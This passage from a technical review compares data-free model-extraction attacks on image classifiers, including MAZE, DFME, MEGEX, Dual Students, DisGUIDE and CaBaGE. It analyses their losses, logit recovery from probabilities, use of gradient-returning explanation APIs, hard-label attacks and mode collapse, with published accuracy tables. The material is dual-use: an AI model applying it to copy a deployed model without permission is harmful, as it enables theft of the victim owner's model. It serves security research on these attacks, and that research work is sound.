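The two groups agree that a large $m$ wastes queries but disagree about $m=1$ on harder tasks. Their attacks use different losses, optimisers and network designs, and neither group isolated the cause of the disagreement.

Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with perfect gradients, computed using the victim's weights. Accuracy rose by only 3.8% on average at the reduced budgets, and the difference was negligible at 30 million queries. They conclude that the estimates are reasonably accurate, but with a cosine of 0.057, that is hard to accept for any single estimate. More likely, something else was limiting MAZE, and the choice of loss is a good candidate.

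### Why the KL gradient fades

MAZE measures disagreement with the KL divergence. Let $s_k$ be the surrogate's logits, so that $\log S_i=s_i-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\,\|\,S)=\sum_i V_i\log V_i-\sum_i V_i s_i+\log\sum_j e^{s_j},$$

where the last term uses the fact that the victim's probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to one logit leaves

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial s_k}=S_k-V_k .$$

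The gradient is the surrogate's probabilities minus the victim's, so it approaches zero as the two sets of probabilities get closer. If the victim returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the surrogate returns (0.69, 0.205, 0.105), the gradient is (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005).

DFME's loss, known as the $\ell_1$ loss, compares the victim's logits $v_i$ with the surrogate's:

$$\mathcal L_{\ell_1}=\sum_i|v_i-s_i|,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\ell_1}}{\partial s_k}=\operatorname{sign}(s_k-v_k).$$

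In the same example, that gradient is (−1, 1, 1), and it would stay the same size if the gap were a thousand times smaller. This may be a drawback for training the surrogate, because when it nearly agrees with the victim, its steps get shorter only when the learning rate falls. DFME cuts the learning rate three times during a run.

These are gradients with respect to the surrogate's logits, though, and the generator needs the gradient with respect to the image. Truong and colleagues work out both losses for a surrogate close to the victim. If $V_i=S_i(1+\delta_i)$ with every $\delta_i$ small, then

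$$\nabla_x\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\sum_i\delta_i\,(\nabla_x V_i-\nabla_x S_i),\qquad \nabla_x\mathcal L_{\ell_1}=\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(v_i-s_i)\,(\nabla_x v_i-\nabla_x s_i).$$

The KL gradient contains the small factors $\delta_i$, and the $\ell_1$ gradient has signs in their place. But both also contain the difference between the two models' *input gradients*, which describe how their outputs change with the image. If the models agree throughout a small neighbourhood of $x$, their input gradients there are equal, so the $\ell_1$ gradient vanishes too.

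The $\ell_1$ loss is therefore most useful when the models agree on the generator's images but respond differently to changes the generator hasn't yet tried. This situation is plausible because agreement on the thin surface of images the generator can produce barely constrains the models' slopes in directions that lead off it. If the models' input gradients also converge, the gradients of both losses shrink, and that of the KL divergence should shrink faster because of the extra factor.

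Even that isn't certain for every image, because the terms in the $\ell_1$ sum can point in opposite directions and cancel, so comparing individual terms doesn't show which total is larger. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim without further assumptions about the data or about how the surrogate converges, but their measurements fit it. As the surrogate's accuracy approached the victim's, the KL gradient with respect to the image shrank markedly, while the $\ell_1$ gradient shrank more slowly and by less.

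### How much the loss matters

The effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy was large. Truong and colleagues used a 34-layer victim and an 18-layer surrogate, both ResNets, a standard network design. They changed one part of DFME at a time and also reran MAZE from its published description.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| DFME with $\ell_1$ on recovered logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
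| DFME with KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| DFME with $\ell_1$ on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| MAZE, as rerun by Truong and colleagues | 45.6% | 91.1% |

DFME reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, not counting any the group spent tuning the attack. Nguyen and colleagues later reran DFME with the same number of queries and got only 59.09%, in a setup where the victim's images had a different range of pixel values from the generator's.

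The advantage of $\ell_1$ over KL also appears without gradient estimation. Fang and colleagues, who had the teacher's weights, compared four losses on CIFAR-10: mean absolute error (the $\ell_1$ loss divided by the number of outputs), mean squared error, a mixture of the two, and KL divergence. Mean absolute error gave the best student.

Vanishing gradients may not be the whole reason. DFME's generator uses Adam, which largely compensates for a gradient that is merely smaller. DFME also uses the same loss for both networks, so the comparison doesn't separate the generator's benefit from the surrogate's. Switching from KL to $\ell_1$ also means switching from probabilities to logits. The KL divergence gives very little weight to classes to which the victim assigns low probability, while the $\ell_1$ loss counts an error in every logit equally, so the surrogate may learn more from each answer.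 Running $\ell_1$ on probabilities would help separate these explanations, but Truong and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Recovering logits from probabilities

The $\ell_1$ loss needs the victim's logits, and a service that offers soft labels normally returns probabilities. The softmax that produces them discards one piece of information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they determine the logits only up to that constant:

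$$\log V_i(x)=v_i(x)+C(x),\qquad C(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{v_j(x)} .$$

The constant is the same for every class but differs from image to image. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities over the $n$ classes:

$$v_i^*(x)=\log V_i(x)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log V_j(x)=v_i(x)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j(x).$$

Suppose the victim returns the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Their natural logarithms are about (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30), with a mean of −1.42. Subtracting the mean gives (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), and applying a softmax to these numbers recovers the original probabilities.

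The recovered values equal the true logits only if the true logits average zero. Truong and colleagues checked this on three trained networks of different designs and found means of at most 0.00002 in magnitude, with an equally small average error in the recovered logits. Plain log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, which is about the size of the logits themselves. A surrogate trained on them has to learn a different offset for every image, although the offset doesn't affect its predictions. This probably explains the 73.2% in the table.

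The near-zero means are probably a by-product of ordinary training. The gradient of the usual classification loss, like that of the KL divergence, sums to zero across the classes, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together through the last layer's weights. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks weights, removes any shared offset the logits started with.

An attacker can avoid relying on this by centring the surrogate's logits the same way as the victim's, so that the loss depends only on the two sets of probabilities. The formula still works only if every class has a probability above zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

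### When the victim supplies the gradient

Some services return explanations with their predictions. A common explanation for an image classifier is a map of the pixels that mattered most. The simplest such map, called Vanilla Gradient, is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the image, $\partial V/\partial x$, which is the one term the attacker lacks.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) builds an attack on this observation. It assumes that the victim returns, with each answer, the gradient of every class probability with respect to every pixel value, which is 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker uses these in the chain rule to compute the generator's gradient exactly, with one query per image and no nudged copies. With the same numbers of steps, a round takes 6/7 as many queries as DFME and 3/8 as many as MAZE.

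The attack otherwise follows DFME, whose code Miura and colleagues adapted and reran for comparison. They averaged five runs of each method, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the $\ell_1$ loss:

| Queries | Exact gradients (MEGEX) | Estimated gradients (DFME, rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

Exact gradients gave a better surrogate with 10 million queries than estimated gradients did with 20 million. The comparison may overstate the exact method's advantage, because the rerun of DFME scored well below the original 88.1%, but the exact method's 92.3% is higher than that too. Both averages are probably somewhat high, since Miura and colleagues stopped and restarted any run still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. On SVHN, the two methods tied at 92.5%.

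This is consistent with the finding that ten directions were no better than one, because ten directions only raise the cosine from 0.018 to 0.057, while an exact gradient raises it to 1. An attacker who has to query the victim for each direction can't get close to 1.

With the KL divergence, both methods reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries, so exact gradients made no difference. Miura and colleagues attribute this to gradients that point the right way but are too small to train the generator efficiently. Whatever the reason, the choice of loss limited accuracy, and the same may be true of MAZE, which also uses the KL divergence and gained little from exact gradients.

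MEGEX needs the victim to return exact gradients for every class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a service that explained only its top class would supply one tenth of the numbers the attack uses. Other popular explanation methods, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, average gradients over several altered versions of the image, so they don't give the exact gradient at the original image. Miura and colleagues leave attacks on those methods to future work.

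## Replacing the victim with a second surrogate

MEGEX needs a victim that returns more than soft labels, but many services return only hard labels, and forward differences don't work with those. Suppose a victim gives an image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where 0.7 is the probability of "cat", and a nudge of 0.001 changes them to (0.7002, 0.1999, 0.0999). An attacker who sees only hard labels gets "cat" both times and measures no change.

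*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss built on hard labels as a step function. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundaries. If a nudge to the input crosses a boundary, dividing the jump by the nudge's size, 0.001, makes it a thousand times larger, and the result is useless as an estimate of the slope.

The surrogate's output still changes smoothly, so the gradient estimate isn't zero, but it includes only the half that runs through the surrogate. The generator is therefore trained to produce images for which the surrogate assigns low probability to the victim's current label, treating that label as fixed. When Beetham and colleagues ran DFME on hard labels, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88.10% to 56.35% with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and to 68.40% with the best-performing loss.

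Distance to the decision boundary can replace the missing slope. Cheng and colleagues measure how far an image must move in a given direction before its label changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, and a binary search can find it from hard labels alone. They used it to craft adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, which took an average of 41,000 to 134,000 queries each. Even at 41,000 queries per image, DFME's 20 million queries would cover only about 490 images.

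Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, applied the idea to distillation by rebuilding soft labels from these distances, giving another class more probability the closer the image is to that class's region. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, put the number of queries Wang's method needs at 4,000 million.

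Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS, uses about 8 million queries. It replaces the victim with the surrogate wherever the generator needs a gradient. Since that leaves only one model, the generator can't be trained to produce images on which the victim and surrogate disagree. Instead, they train it like a GAN to imitate unrelated photographs or computer-drawn shapes, and add a class-diversity loss that encourages it to cover all the classes.

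### Two surrogates, one set of answers

Beetham and colleagues' method, Dual Students, brings disagreement back by training two surrogates, $S_1$ and $S_2$, which start from different random weights. In each round, the generator takes one step towards images on which the surrogates' outputs differ:

$$\max_G\;\mathbb E_z\,\big\|S_1(G(z))-S_2(G(z))\big\|_1$$

The attacker owns both surrogates, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of this quantity. The attacker then sends five new batches to the victim and trains both surrogates on those images and the victim's answers. If the victim returns hard labels, the surrogates train with cross-entropy, and the generator's loss stays the same.

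The generator no longer uses any queries. With DFME's batch size of 256, a round takes 1,280 queries instead of 1,792, or 5/7 as many, and every answer trains the surrogates. A budget of 20 million queries therefore yields 20 million labelled images, compared with DFME's 14.3 million. The method needs more computation because it trains two surrogates instead of one.

### What disagreement proves

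For any image $x$, the difference between the surrogates is the sum of two differences that involve the victim:

$$S_1(x)-S_2(x)=\big(S_1(x)-V(x)\big)+\big(V(x)-S_2(x)\big).$$

The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\|\le\|S_1(x)-V(x)\|+\|S_2(x)-V(x)\|.$$

This is the triangle inequality, and Beetham and colleagues base their method on it. The right-hand side is the surrogates' total error in copying the victim. If the surrogates' outputs differ by some amount, at least one of them must differ from the victim's by at least half that amount. Likewise, with hard labels, if the surrogates predict different classes, at least one of them must differ from the victim.

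However, the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error. Beetham and colleagues claim that when the generator increases the disagreement, at least one surrogate must be getting further from the victim. That doesn't follow. Suppose the victim's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on each of two images:

| | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Disagreement | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 2.4 |
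| Image B | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The generator's objective favors image B over image A because the two surrogates disagree more on B. However, both surrogates predict the wrong class on A and are closer to the victim on B, where the error is two thirds lower.

Agreement between the surrogates therefore doesn't show that they match the victim, because they may share an error. If they also agree on all nearby images, the gradient is zero and the generator gets no signal. Every training image goes to the victim, so the surrogates can still unlearn a shared error if the generator happens to produce an image that exposes it, but nothing steers the generator towards such images. DFME's gradient, though noisy, does steer the generator towards them, because it is estimated from the difference between the surrogate's and the victim's outputs.

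### How common shared errors are

Two networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and counted how often their answers differed on test images. If each network is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, the disagreement rate $D$ can range from 0, if they make identical errors, to $2\varepsilon$, if they never err on the same image. The measured rate was close to $\varepsilon$, even for pairs trained on the same data.

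This puts a limit on the hidden errors. Let $b$ be the fraction of images that both networks get wrong, and $c$ the part of $b$ where their wrong answers differ. The networks disagree when exactly one is wrong or when both are wrong in different ways, so

$$D=2(\varepsilon-b)+c,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad b-c=\varepsilon-\frac{D+c}{2}\le\varepsilon-\frac D2 .$$

Here $b-c$ is the fraction of images on which both networks give the same wrong answer, so their disagreement doesn't reveal these errors. If $D=\varepsilon$, such images could account for up to half of each network's errors. For pairs that differed only in their initial weights, as in Dual Students, $\varepsilon$ was typically 1 to 1.3 times $D$, which raises the limit to about 60%. These networks learned from real images, so the figures are only a rough guide to surrogates trained on generated ones.

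The surrogates may also become more alike as training goes on. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) describes this in two networks trained together on partly mislabelled data. The networks start out different because of their random weights and gradually converge. The paper's remedy is to train them only on examples where they disagree. The generator in Dual Students has a similar effect because it keeps producing such examples.

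An attacker without labelled test images could estimate the surrogates' accuracy from how often they disagree if the networks are jointly well *calibrated*, meaning that classes to which they give a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that average disagreement equals average error under this condition. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration gets worse as disagreement increases. They also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which a data-free attacker doesn't have.

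### Gradients and accuracy

Beetham and colleagues compared their generator's gradients with ideal gradients computed using the victim's weights. They scaled the gradients to a common length and measured the distance between them, for generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs. In their plots, Dual Students' gradients are closer to the ideal than those from forward differences, with both soft and hard labels.

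Forward differences are an easy baseline to beat, though, because a one-direction estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. With a cosine of 0.018 and both vectors scaled to length 1, the estimate is about 1.40 from the true gradient, while perpendicular vectors are 1.414 apart. The comparison also leaves out that, with soft labels, the errors of forward differences are mostly random and tend to cancel over many images, whereas an error that both surrogates share affects the gradient in the same way each time.

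The accuracies are better evidence. In the next table, the budget is 20 million queries for the two CIFAR datasets and 2 million for the others.

| Dataset | Victim | DFME, soft labels | Dual Students, soft | DFME, hard labels | Dual Students, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
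| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

Dual Students is more accurate in every row, and the gap is usually larger with hard labels. Part of the gain may not come from the generator, because the Dual Students figures are for the averaged outputs of two networks, which are usually more accurate than the outputs of one. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, the method barely works. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which has no term that spreads the images across classes.

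Query counts at a given accuracy help to separate Dual Students' two possible advantages over DFME, generator steps that use no queries and better gradients. The query-free steps alone should cut the total to 71% of DFME's. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, Dual Students reached 75% accuracy with 3.57 million queries and DFME with 4.89 million, a ratio of 73%. The ratio was 79% at 80% accuracy and 56% at 85% (6.43 million against 11.56 million). Better gradients therefore seem to help only late in the attack, which fits Truong and colleagues' view that precision is wasted on a poor surrogate.

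Beetham and colleagues also varied the number of surrogate steps per generator step. This test shows the effect of the balance between the networks much more clearly than Nguyen and colleagues' test of generator steps. With four, five or six surrogate steps, accuracy stayed between 91.07% and 91.34%. It fell to 66.59% with one step and 76.05% with ten.

Dual Students can also improve a surrogate already trained by another method. Beetham and colleagues took a surrogate that DFMS had trained on hard labels to 79.61% accuracy, paired it with an untrained one, and ran Dual Students for another million queries. Accuracy rose to 85.06%. In another test, they hid the number of classes from the attacker and added an output to the surrogates whenever the victim returned a new label. The surrogates still reached 74.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels.

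Adversarial examples fooled the victim more often when they were crafted on a Dual Students surrogate than on a model trained on the victim's own data. On CIFAR-10, examples crafted on the surrogate succeeded 91.04% of the time with soft labels and 62.21% with hard labels, compared with 55.01% for examples crafted on the model trained on that data.

*DiMEx* (2026), a later extraction attack, lists heavy computation and a slow start as the weaknesses of Dual Students. A slow start is to be expected, since the surrogates' disagreements at first come only from their random initial weights, which have nothing to do with the victim.

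### DisGUIDE

Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, also train two surrogates on identical data. Their disagreement loss uses the standard deviation across surrogates, which extends to more than two. Let $p_{ck}(x)$ be the probability that surrogate $c$ gives to class $k$. For $C$ surrogates, $K$ classes and a batch of $N$ images, the generator minimises, up to a constant factor,

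$$\mathcal L_D=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{std}\big(p_{1k}(x_i),\dots,p_{Ck}(x_i)\big).$$

With two surrogates, the standard deviation of two probabilities is half the gap between them, so 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.1. The loss is therefore a rescaled $\ell_1$ distance between the surrogates' probabilities, and the triangle inequality applies as before.

DisGUIDE adds a class-diversity loss and experience replay, and turns an eighth of the generated images grey. After each generator step, the surrogates train on one new batch and three stored ones. The finished copy adds the two surrogates' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. The DisGUIDE figures below are means of five runs with 95% confidence intervals, and the DFMS figures come from Sanyal and colleagues.

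| Dataset and labels | Queries | DisGUIDE's victim | DFMS | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 95.54% | 91.24% | 94.02 ± 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 95.54% | 84.51% | 87.93 ± 1.74% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 77.52% | not reported | 69.47 ± 0.88% |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 77.70% | 43.56% | 62.04 ± 1.03% |

With soft labels on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE's copy came within 1.5 points of the victim. DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.10% accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries, compared with DFME's 20 million. Its largest improvement over DFMS was on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, where the victim and the surrogates had the same 18-layer design. Against a 34-layer victim, accuracy was 58.72%. Nguyen and colleagues, who kept the two surrogates and the standard-deviation loss in their own attack, got lower figures when they reran DisGUIDE.

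The second surrogate can't explain all of this, because Dual Students also has one and reached only 9.77% on CIFAR-100 with hard labels and twice the queries. Most of the difference between the two methods must come from DisGUIDE's other components and settings. For instance, converting some of the images to grayscale raised hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.54% to 87.93%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

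Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogates "could agree on incorrect predictions completely". They didn't see this happen, and suggest retraining if it does. An attacker could detect such agreement by comparing the surrogates' predictions on the generator's images with the victim's labels. This check would miss errors the surrogates share on images that the generator never produces.

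### Hard labels with a single surrogate

In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) deal with hard labels using only one surrogate, and choose queries by its uncertainty. Their victims have gone through *adversarial training*, which uses adversarial examples as training data so that small alterations to an input are less likely to change the model's answer. They aim to copy this robustness as well as the accuracy.

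Each cycle of the attack has two stages. The generator first makes a batch of 256 images that the current surrogate assigns to randomly chosen classes, and the attacker stores them. The surrogate then trains for 500 steps on altered versions of stored images. Before each query, the attacker changes the image in ten small steps that increase the entropy of the surrogate's output,

$$H(x)=-\sum_k S_k(x)\log S_k(x),$$

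where $S_k(x)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $k$. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the image moves towards the surrogate's decision boundaries. A hard label is informative there because it shows which side of the boundary the victim puts the image on.

After 300 cycles, the attacker had used 38.4 million queries on variations of only 76,800 generated images. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 77.86% accuracy, compared with the victim's 82.57%. On test images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, the surrogate scored 39.51% and the victim scored 47.91%.

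The weak point is that the generator learns only from the surrogate. It can overfit by finding patterns that this particular surrogate takes for a frog but that mean nothing to the victim. Yuan and colleagues use three safeguards:

- The generator takes only ten steps per batch, which limits how closely it can fit the surrogate's quirks.
- Random alterations to the images during these steps make fragile patterns less effective.
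- Label smoothing asks for slightly less than full confidence in the chosen class, so the generator gains less from extreme patterns.

Removing the random alterations cut accuracy to 74.99%, while removing label smoothing cut it only to 77.10%. The evidence for limiting the steps is weaker. In the appendix to *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, ten steps gave the highest accuracy, but 20 steps (76.81%) did better than 15 (75.39%), and three (76.98%) did better than five (76.10%). Differences of this size could be due to chance.

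The safeguards don't help with errors the surrogate makes confidently, because those errors have low entropy. Similarly, two surrogates don't disagree where they make the same mistake.

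## Mode collapse and class imbalance

The disagreement loss scores each image separately, so it doesn't require the images in a batch to differ from each other. If $\mathcal L(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, then for any generator

$$\mathbb E_z\big[\mathcal L(G(z))\big]\le\max_x\mathcal L(x),$$

and a generator that turns every noise vector into the single worst image reaches this maximum. As long as the surrogates stay fixed, complete mode collapse gives the generator its best possible score.

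A GAN has the same weakness when its discriminator stays fixed, because the generator scores best by repeating its most convincing image. But the discriminator also trains on real images, so it can learn that this image is far more common among generated images than among real ones. An extractor has no real images, so a repeated image loses its high score only when the surrogates learn the victim's output for it. The generator then moves to another region where the surrogates and the victim differ. Collapse in extraction can therefore occur in a series of narrow regions, and in each one the attacker pays for many near-duplicate queries that add little information.

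Early papers differ on how serious mode collapse is. *DaST* (2020), which describes a black-box attack, argues that an unconstrained generator probably covers only a small range of inputs, so training can't work. It proposes a generator whose output class the attacker can control. *Generative Adversarial Simulator* (2020) instead treats disagreement with the student as part of the solution. In its toy example, which has three classes of points in a plane, a generator trained only on entropy losses can miss whole clusters of data, and adding disagreement pushes it towards them. Both views may be right, since disagreement favours a narrow batch in any one round but a change of region over many rounds.

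### Three forms of collapse

When mode collapse is most complete, the generator nearly ignores its noise input and produces almost the same image every time. An attacker can check for this by comparing images made from different noise vectors. *IDEAL* (2022) compared them by eye for attacks on MNIST and found very similar patterns in the images from DFME and from Wang's decision-based method.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran DFME and DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with only 5,000 queries. The generated images looked like similar patches of noise, and with soft labels the surrogates reached 10.8% and 13.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper attributes this to mode collapse and a failure to converge, but the small query budget is a simpler explanation. DFME normally uses 1,792 queries per round, so its generator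 would have taken only two or three steps, which is too little training for mode collapse to be a useful diagnosis.

Judging collapse by eye can also mislead because images that look alike to a person may still differ in ways that help train a network. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows CIFAR-10 images from several distillation methods and concludes that their generators collapsed. Two of these methods, from Micaelli and Storkey and from Fang and colleagues, still produced fairly accurate students.

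The same paper measures diversity with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features that the Inception network extracts from generated and original images. It uses this in preference to the older Inception Score, which depends on Inception's training on ImageNet, a different set of photographs. Neither score suits an attacker. The distance requires the original images, and it favours realistic pictures, which a generator trained on disagreement is not rewarded for producing.

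A generator can also produce varied images that fall into only a few classes. This is easier to detect, because the attacker already has the victim's labels and can count them. It can also show in the surrogate's predictions. Rosenthal and colleagues ran DisGUIDE nine times against a small MNIST network with 25,000 queries, and the surrogate's accuracy was 11.35 ± 0.00%. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so the surrogate almost certainly classified every image as a 1.

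Finally, the generator may cover every class but produce little variety within each. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) shows a generator whose automobiles look realistic but are all red. Class counts would not reveal this, and a surrogate trained on such images might learn to recognize automobiles by their redness. That generator was trained to make images that the teacher classifies confidently, and the paper suggests that a single successful image can make the loss vanish, which leaves little incentive to find others. Rewarding disagreement between the teacher and the surrogate should help, because red automobiles score lower once the surrogate has learned to match the teacher on them.

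### The class-diversity loss

The most common remedy targets missing classes. Addepalli and colleagues introduced the *class-diversity loss* in 2020 for distillation, Sanyal and colleagues adopted it for DFMS, and Nguyen and colleagues were still using it in 2025. For a batch of $N$ images, it averages the surrogate's probability for each class $j$ and takes the negative entropy of the averages:

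$$\alpha_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_j(x_i),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j .$$

The generator minimises this loss, which means that it maximises the entropy. With ten classes, the entropy is highest when every $\alpha_j$ is 0.1, at $\log 10\approx2.30$. If one class has 90% of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is only

$$-0.9\log0.9-0.1\log\frac{0.1}{9}\approx0.54 .$$

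The loss's gradient toward balance is strongest when the classes are most imbalanced. In the 90% batch, moving a little probability from the common class to a rare one raises the entropy by about 4.4 times the amount moved, whereas in a balanced batch a small move has almost no effect.

Because the loss depends only on the batch average, very different batches can have the same loss. The next table also gives the average entropy of the individual images, which is not part of the loss.

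| Batch, ten classes | Entropy of the average (what the loss uses) | Average entropy per image |
|---|---|---|
| Varied images, each clearly in one class, evenly spread | 2.30 | 0 |
| Images clearly in one class, 90% of them in the same class | 0.54 | 0 |
| Every image equally likely to be any class | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One image per class, each repeated many times | 2.30 | 0 |

A batch of completely ambiguous images gets a perfect score, even if the victim puts them all in the same class. Subtracting the average entropy per image would expose this batch, since the difference is zero. DisGUIDE's disagreement loss provides some protection, because two surrogates that both give every class a probability of 0.1 agree exactly. No measure based only on class probabilities, including this subtraction, would expose the repeated images in the last row.

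The class-balance loss also depends on how well the surrogate classifies images, because an attacker can't backpropagate through the victim and has to use the surrogate's predictions instead. An untrained surrogate typically gives similar probabilities to every class, which makes almost any batch look balanced. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may need a few training iterations to become meaningful. Sanyal and colleagues reduce the problem by training a surrogate on 50,000 labelled images before using it to train the generator.

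Sanyal and colleagues also measured the effect of the class-diversity loss. They attacked a small CIFAR-10 victim with hard labels and up to 7.6 million queries, using a generator that started from computer-drawn shapes. The loss raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Without it, the generated images were spread unevenly over the classes, and before this training stage the generator had produced very few images in three of the ten classes. The weight of the loss made little difference in a related test with photographs of unrelated objects, where weights from 100 to 1,000 all gave accuracies between 69.1% and 69.7%.

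This is good evidence that the class-diversity loss helps in DFMS, but it may help less in a game that also uses disagreement. Dual Students has no such loss, and Beetham and colleagues found that its generator still covered the CIFAR-10 classes more evenly than DFME's. DisGUIDE's published stability tests vary other settings but always keep the loss, so they don't measure how much it helps.

Turning an eighth of DisGUIDE's generated images grey may also help balance the classes. Rosenthal and colleagues took the idea from Sanyal and colleagues, whose drawn shapes covered the classes more evenly in grey than in colour. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with hard labels rose from 85.54% to 87.93%, but this could be chance, since the difference is about 2.4 ± 3.0 points if the two sets of runs were independent. With soft labels, accuracy barely changed, from 93.25% to 93.36%. If grey images do help, one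 plausible reason is that they stop the generator from relying on colour to get its images assigned to a class, but the test measured only accuracy, not class balance.

### CaBaGE

Other remedies change how the generator works. *ES Attack* (2020) adds a "mode seeking" term, a technique from GAN research that directly discourages near-identical images by rewarding large differences between images made from different noise vectors. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* trains a new generator for every batch and discards it afterward, so a collapsed generator can spoil only one batch.

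Using several generators is another old idea. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* gives each generator its own set of classes, while *Data-Free Network Quantization With Adversarial Knowledge Distillation* (2020) trains several generators against several students. The second paper argues that averaging over students reduces noise and favours images that all the students match poorly.

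CaBaGE combines several generators with rules for choosing and storing queries. It keeps DisGUIDE's two surrogates and its losses for the generator. With ten known classes, a round works as follows:

1. Eight generators train for three batches of 250 images, each making an eighth of every batch. The class-diversity loss covers the whole batch, so if one generator makes too many birds, the others can make fewer.
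2. The generators make 1,000 candidate images. The surrogates predict a class for each and measure their disagreement on it, which uses no queries.
3. The attacker selects 25 images from each predicted class, taking those with the most disagreement.
4. If a class has fewer than 25 candidates, the attacker fills half of the empty places with the remaining images that have the most disagreement, whatever their class. Random candidates fill the other half.
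5. The victim labels the 250 selected images, and each surrogate takes one training step on them.
6. The attacker stores each image in a separate memory for the class that the victim gave it. When a memory is full, images that the surrogates find easy are more likely to be replaced.
7. The surrogates take 12 more steps on stored images, drawn equally from every class.

Like the class-diversity loss, the selection in step 3 depends on the surrogates' predictions. The memories use the victim's labels, so they can correct an imbalance that those predictions don't show. But they can't supply variety that the generators never produced, and a rare class may contribute the same few images repeatedly.

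Rosenthal and colleagues compared CaBaGE with DisGUIDE's published results for 34-layer victims, which had accuracies of about 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and labels | Budget | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE | Queries CaBaGE needed to match DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 94.02% | 94.36% | 16.04 million |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 87.93% | 89.28% | 6.32 million |
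| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 69.47% | 75.96% | 2.43 million |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 58.72% | 64.45% | 6.07 million |

Fidelity improved too. With soft labels on CIFAR-100, it rose from 77.64% in a rerun of DisGUIDE to 89.56%.

Not all of this can be attributed to better class balance. CaBaGE uses four times as many replay steps as DisGUIDE and three times as many generator steps. With soft labels, it also trains the surrogates on recovered logits, while DisGUIDE trains them on probabilities, and that choice made a large difference in DFME. The saving on CIFAR-10 with soft labels may be partly due to the training schedule, since CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE almost immediately after its learning rate dropped at 16 million queries, 80% of the budget.

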